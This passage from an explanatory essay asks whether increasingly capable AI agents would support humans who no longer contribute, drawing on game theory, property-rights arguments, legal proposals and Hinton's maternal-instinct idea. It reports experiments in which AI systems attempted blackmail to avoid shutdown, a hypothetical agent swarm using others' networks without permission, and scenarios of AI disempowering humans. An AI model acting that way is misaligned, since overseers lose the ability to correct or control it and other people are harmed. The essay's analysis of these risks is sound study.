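The law could also make people irreplaceable. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but humans would have to own. An A-corp would need a human owner however little that person could do, much as a lame old man could live on his songs if others accepted that he owned them. This would protect people only as long as somebody enforced the rule.

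### Would agents honour past help?

People have given AI systems a lot, including the writing they learn from and the computers they run on. An agent might treat this as a reason to look after people later. But the evidence from the Ache mostly concerns people who were expected to recover. A calculating agent would have no reason to repay people who had become permanently useless to it, unless other agents or people punished ingratitude.

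It may also be unclear who owes the favour. Arbel and colleagues imagine a swarm of agents that speeds up a home internet connection by using other people's networks without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. An agent that had received help could vanish in the same way, and its copies might not remember the help. A debt owed by a company would be safer, because a company can outlast the agents that run it and a court can make it pay.

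People may not build much of a record of generosity towards machines either. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

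*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare Samaritan AI agents, which help everyone, with discriminatory agents, which help only cooperative people. If helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the other player 5, a person who meets a Samaritan agent gets 3 points by helping and 5 by refusing. With a discriminatory agent, the person still gets 3 by helping but gets nothing by refusing.

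Samaritans led to more cooperation among humans than discriminatory agents did when people paid little attention to payoffs in choosing whom to imitate, even though only the discriminatory agents reward cooperation. In that case, people often copied the Samaritans simply because they were there. When people mostly imitated whoever did best, discriminatory agents led to more cooperation.

The choice of agent matters more for someone who cannot help at all. A Samaritan would give her 5, while a discriminatory agent might give her nothing. Discriminatory agents can also consider a person's reputation, so in principle they could help someone who had been generous while she was able. But Booker and colleagues fixed the agents' behaviour in advance, so their model does not explain why an agent with its own aims would choose either policy.

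Researchers have also begun to test language models in such games. The 2026 paper that used human behaviour in final rounds as a baseline is titled *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The title indicates that models differ in how they cooperate, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from text that includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that refuses to help in a known last round may be following the textbook answer. A model that helps may do so because its developers trained it to be agreeable. Either way, the points in a game may be unrelated to any longer-term aim. A better test would give an agent a long task and limited resources, then check whether it spent some on a partner who could no longer contribute.

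### Would agents expect to need help themselves?

Each human generation has a reason to support the old because it will grow old too. AI agents do not age, but their developers replace them with better ones. An agent that expected to become obsolete could gain from a rule requiring the more capable to look after those they have overtaken. Humans might then benefit from the same rule.

This would work only if the agent cared about what happened to it after it was replaced. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those systems acted as if they had something to lose. But they were trying to prevent their replacement, and an agent that could do that would not need support from its successors.

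This mechanism would protect humans only if the agent's successors also based their treatment of the agent on how it had treated humans. In an overlapping-generations game between AI systems, a rule of supporting older systems and ignoring humans could be just as stable as one that included humans. An agent that expected never to have a successor would have no reason to follow either rule. The most capable system, which no other system was likely to overtake, might therefore be the least restrained.

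The expectation of becoming dependent could still matter among humans. People whose jobs are safe today may expect AI to replace them later, which gives them a reason to support those who have already lost their work. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a model to explain why this support is often missing. In the model, a movement to restrict AI that replaces workers faces a movement that wants no such restrictions. Each may be split into several parts, and the two sides fight a series of battles until one is defeated.

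If the first movement is split into *m* parts, the second is split into *n*, and the second is *s* times as strong overall, the first movement's chance of winning is

*q* = [1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*] / [1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m* + *n*)].

When *sm* equals *n*, this formula does not apply and the chance is *m*/(*m* + *n*). Suppose the second movement is twice as strong as the first and split into two parts. The first has a 1/5 chance of winning if it is also split in two, and a 1/3 chance if its members unite.

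Uniting takes effort now, while the benefits of winning come later. Suppose one year of those benefits would just make up for each member's effort. A member who values each year about 5 per cent less than the one before expects to gain 2.7 years' worth of benefit from uniting, so the effort is worthwhile. A member who values each year a third less expects only about 0.27 years' worth, so she waits. Future victims who underestimate the danger also have too little reason to join.

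Park and Tegmark illustrate this with digital artists, many of whom decided in 2022 to wait and see. AI image generators then improved greatly within a year. The example fits the model, but it does not show that the artists would have won if they had united. If AI eventually replaced everyone, the last people with bargaining power would have nobody left to support them, so a solidarity movement would have to secure lasting protection before then.

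### Could humans live as retirees?

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to obey the law and respect property, even if the locals don't value their skills. Hanson argued that humans should therefore worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether both live under the same law. If robots used that law to settle disputes with each other, they would have a reason to preserve it, and humans could live comfortably on what they owned.

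In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also suggested that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thought enforcing such contracts would be easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI system will have good values. His proposal has the same weakness as a retirement contract, because somebody must still enforce it when the older party has become weak. One reader replied that property itself is only a social and political convention.

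*The case for AI property rights*, a blog post by guive, offers an answer to that objection. It argues that powerful agents may respect a convention they could easily break, because each fears what would happen to its own property afterwards. For example, the other 49 American states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and seize about $1 trillion of wealth. One reason they do not, according to the post, is that nobody would then trust property rights anywhere. AI agents that robbed humans would similarly have to worry that one of them might be robbed next.

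A simple calculation shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a tenth of all wealth and many equally rich agents own the rest. If the agents take the humans' share and divide it equally, each becomes about 11 per cent richer. If robbing humans creates a chance *p* that an agent will later lose everything, the robbery pays on average only when *p* is below 10 per cent. If humans own just 1 per cent, it pays only when *p* is below 1 per cent. A small human share is therefore safer in this example, because the agents would gain less by taking it.

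But the agents might see no such danger. Alaskans are much like other Americans, so seizing their property would alarm people in other states. The difference between humans and AI systems is easier to see, so agents could agree to protect only each other's property. guive recognises this possibility and two others. A single system might become so powerful that it had nobody to fear, or a group of agents might coordinate well enough to keep the peace among themselves without property rights.

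He thinks that AI will more likely enter the economy gradually, and that humans and AI systems will come to depend on the same laws. He puts the chance of a very rapid burst of self-improvement at 5 to 10 per cent, which is a personal judgement. His argument relies partly on AI abilities being uneven. In the version he last edited in January 2026, he noted that systems good at difficult mathematics still struggled to book flights. Such gaps may close quickly.

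His view has some historical support, since even conquerors often let the people they defeated keep some property. guive's clearest example of profitable expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans killed many of the inhabitants and removed the survivors from their land. The two sides shared no legal system. By contrast, an ice-cream seller on a beach is safe from Amazon although he is far less sophisticated. But the judges and police who protect him are also people, and many have relatives with small businesses. If AI systems came to write and interpret the law, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, that source of sympathy would disappear.

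Some legal scholars want to give AI systems rights as well. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AI systems are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

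According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, merely giving AI systems a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the right some animals have, would do little to protect humans, because it would give the systems nothing to trade. guive points out that the paper's proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. It would therefore help most while people could still contribute, since AI systems would gain nothing from continuing to trade with people who could not. guive's own argument would still apply to those people, because it relies on agents' fear for their own property.

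A-corps might protect people for longer, because their human owners could live on the profits without working. The companies could also be made to pay damages if their agents injured someone. But a rule against injury does not oblige anyone to feed a stranger, and only the owners would receive the profits. If people who own nothing could no longer earn a living from their work, they would be in the same position as the townspeople of the Low Countries who had too little property to arrange care, unless they had already received a share of the companies.

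### Maternal instincts

If AI systems cared about people as a mother cares about her baby, people would not need to be useful or rich to be protected. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, proposed such systems at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects capable agents to try to stay alive and gain more control (Fortune, 2025), and thinks humans will not be able to dominate them. The only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

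Hinton said he did not know how to build such instincts but urged researchers to work on it, according to Entrepreneur. He was still promoting the idea on Canadian radio in February 2026. A columnist for TechCentral.ie (2026) called the idea sexist, which is an objection more to the image than to the proposal that AI systems should care about people.

The comparison with babies overlooks that most babies grow up, while people who had lost their usefulness to AI would probably never regain it. A closer comparison is an adult looking after her old parents, which human families have done much less reliably than caring for babies. Still, people often stay attached to those who are no longer useful to them, and developers could try to train that attachment into an AI system without waiting for it to evolve.

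Competition might then weaken attachment. Old Tsimane people are usually helpless only briefly, but an AI system might have to support humans for as long as humans exist. Suppose two AI-run companies can each grow by 10 per cent a year, but the second spends a twentieth of its profits on people who give nothing back, and so grows by 9.5 per cent. After 50 years, the first company will be only about a quarter larger. If the second spends half its profits instead, the first will be about ten times as large. Attachment could therefore survive competition for a long time if care took only a small part of a large income.

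Even lasting attachment would not guarantee people a say in their own lives. A mother still decides what her baby eats and where it sleeps. Hinton had suggested that a superintelligent system could control people the way an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets, according to TechCentral.ie. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could become like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

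### Should people step aside?

Some writers on AI think humans should let more capable AI systems succeed them rather than try to keep their place. Critics call this view successionism. It is a claim about what would be good, so evidence about which groups cared for their helpless members cannot settle whether it is right.

That evidence does give a reason to be careful about consent. If people came to believe that anyone who could no longer contribute should make way for AI, those who had lost their work might feel pressure to agree even if nobody threatened them. Some old people among the Inuit may have felt similar pressure.
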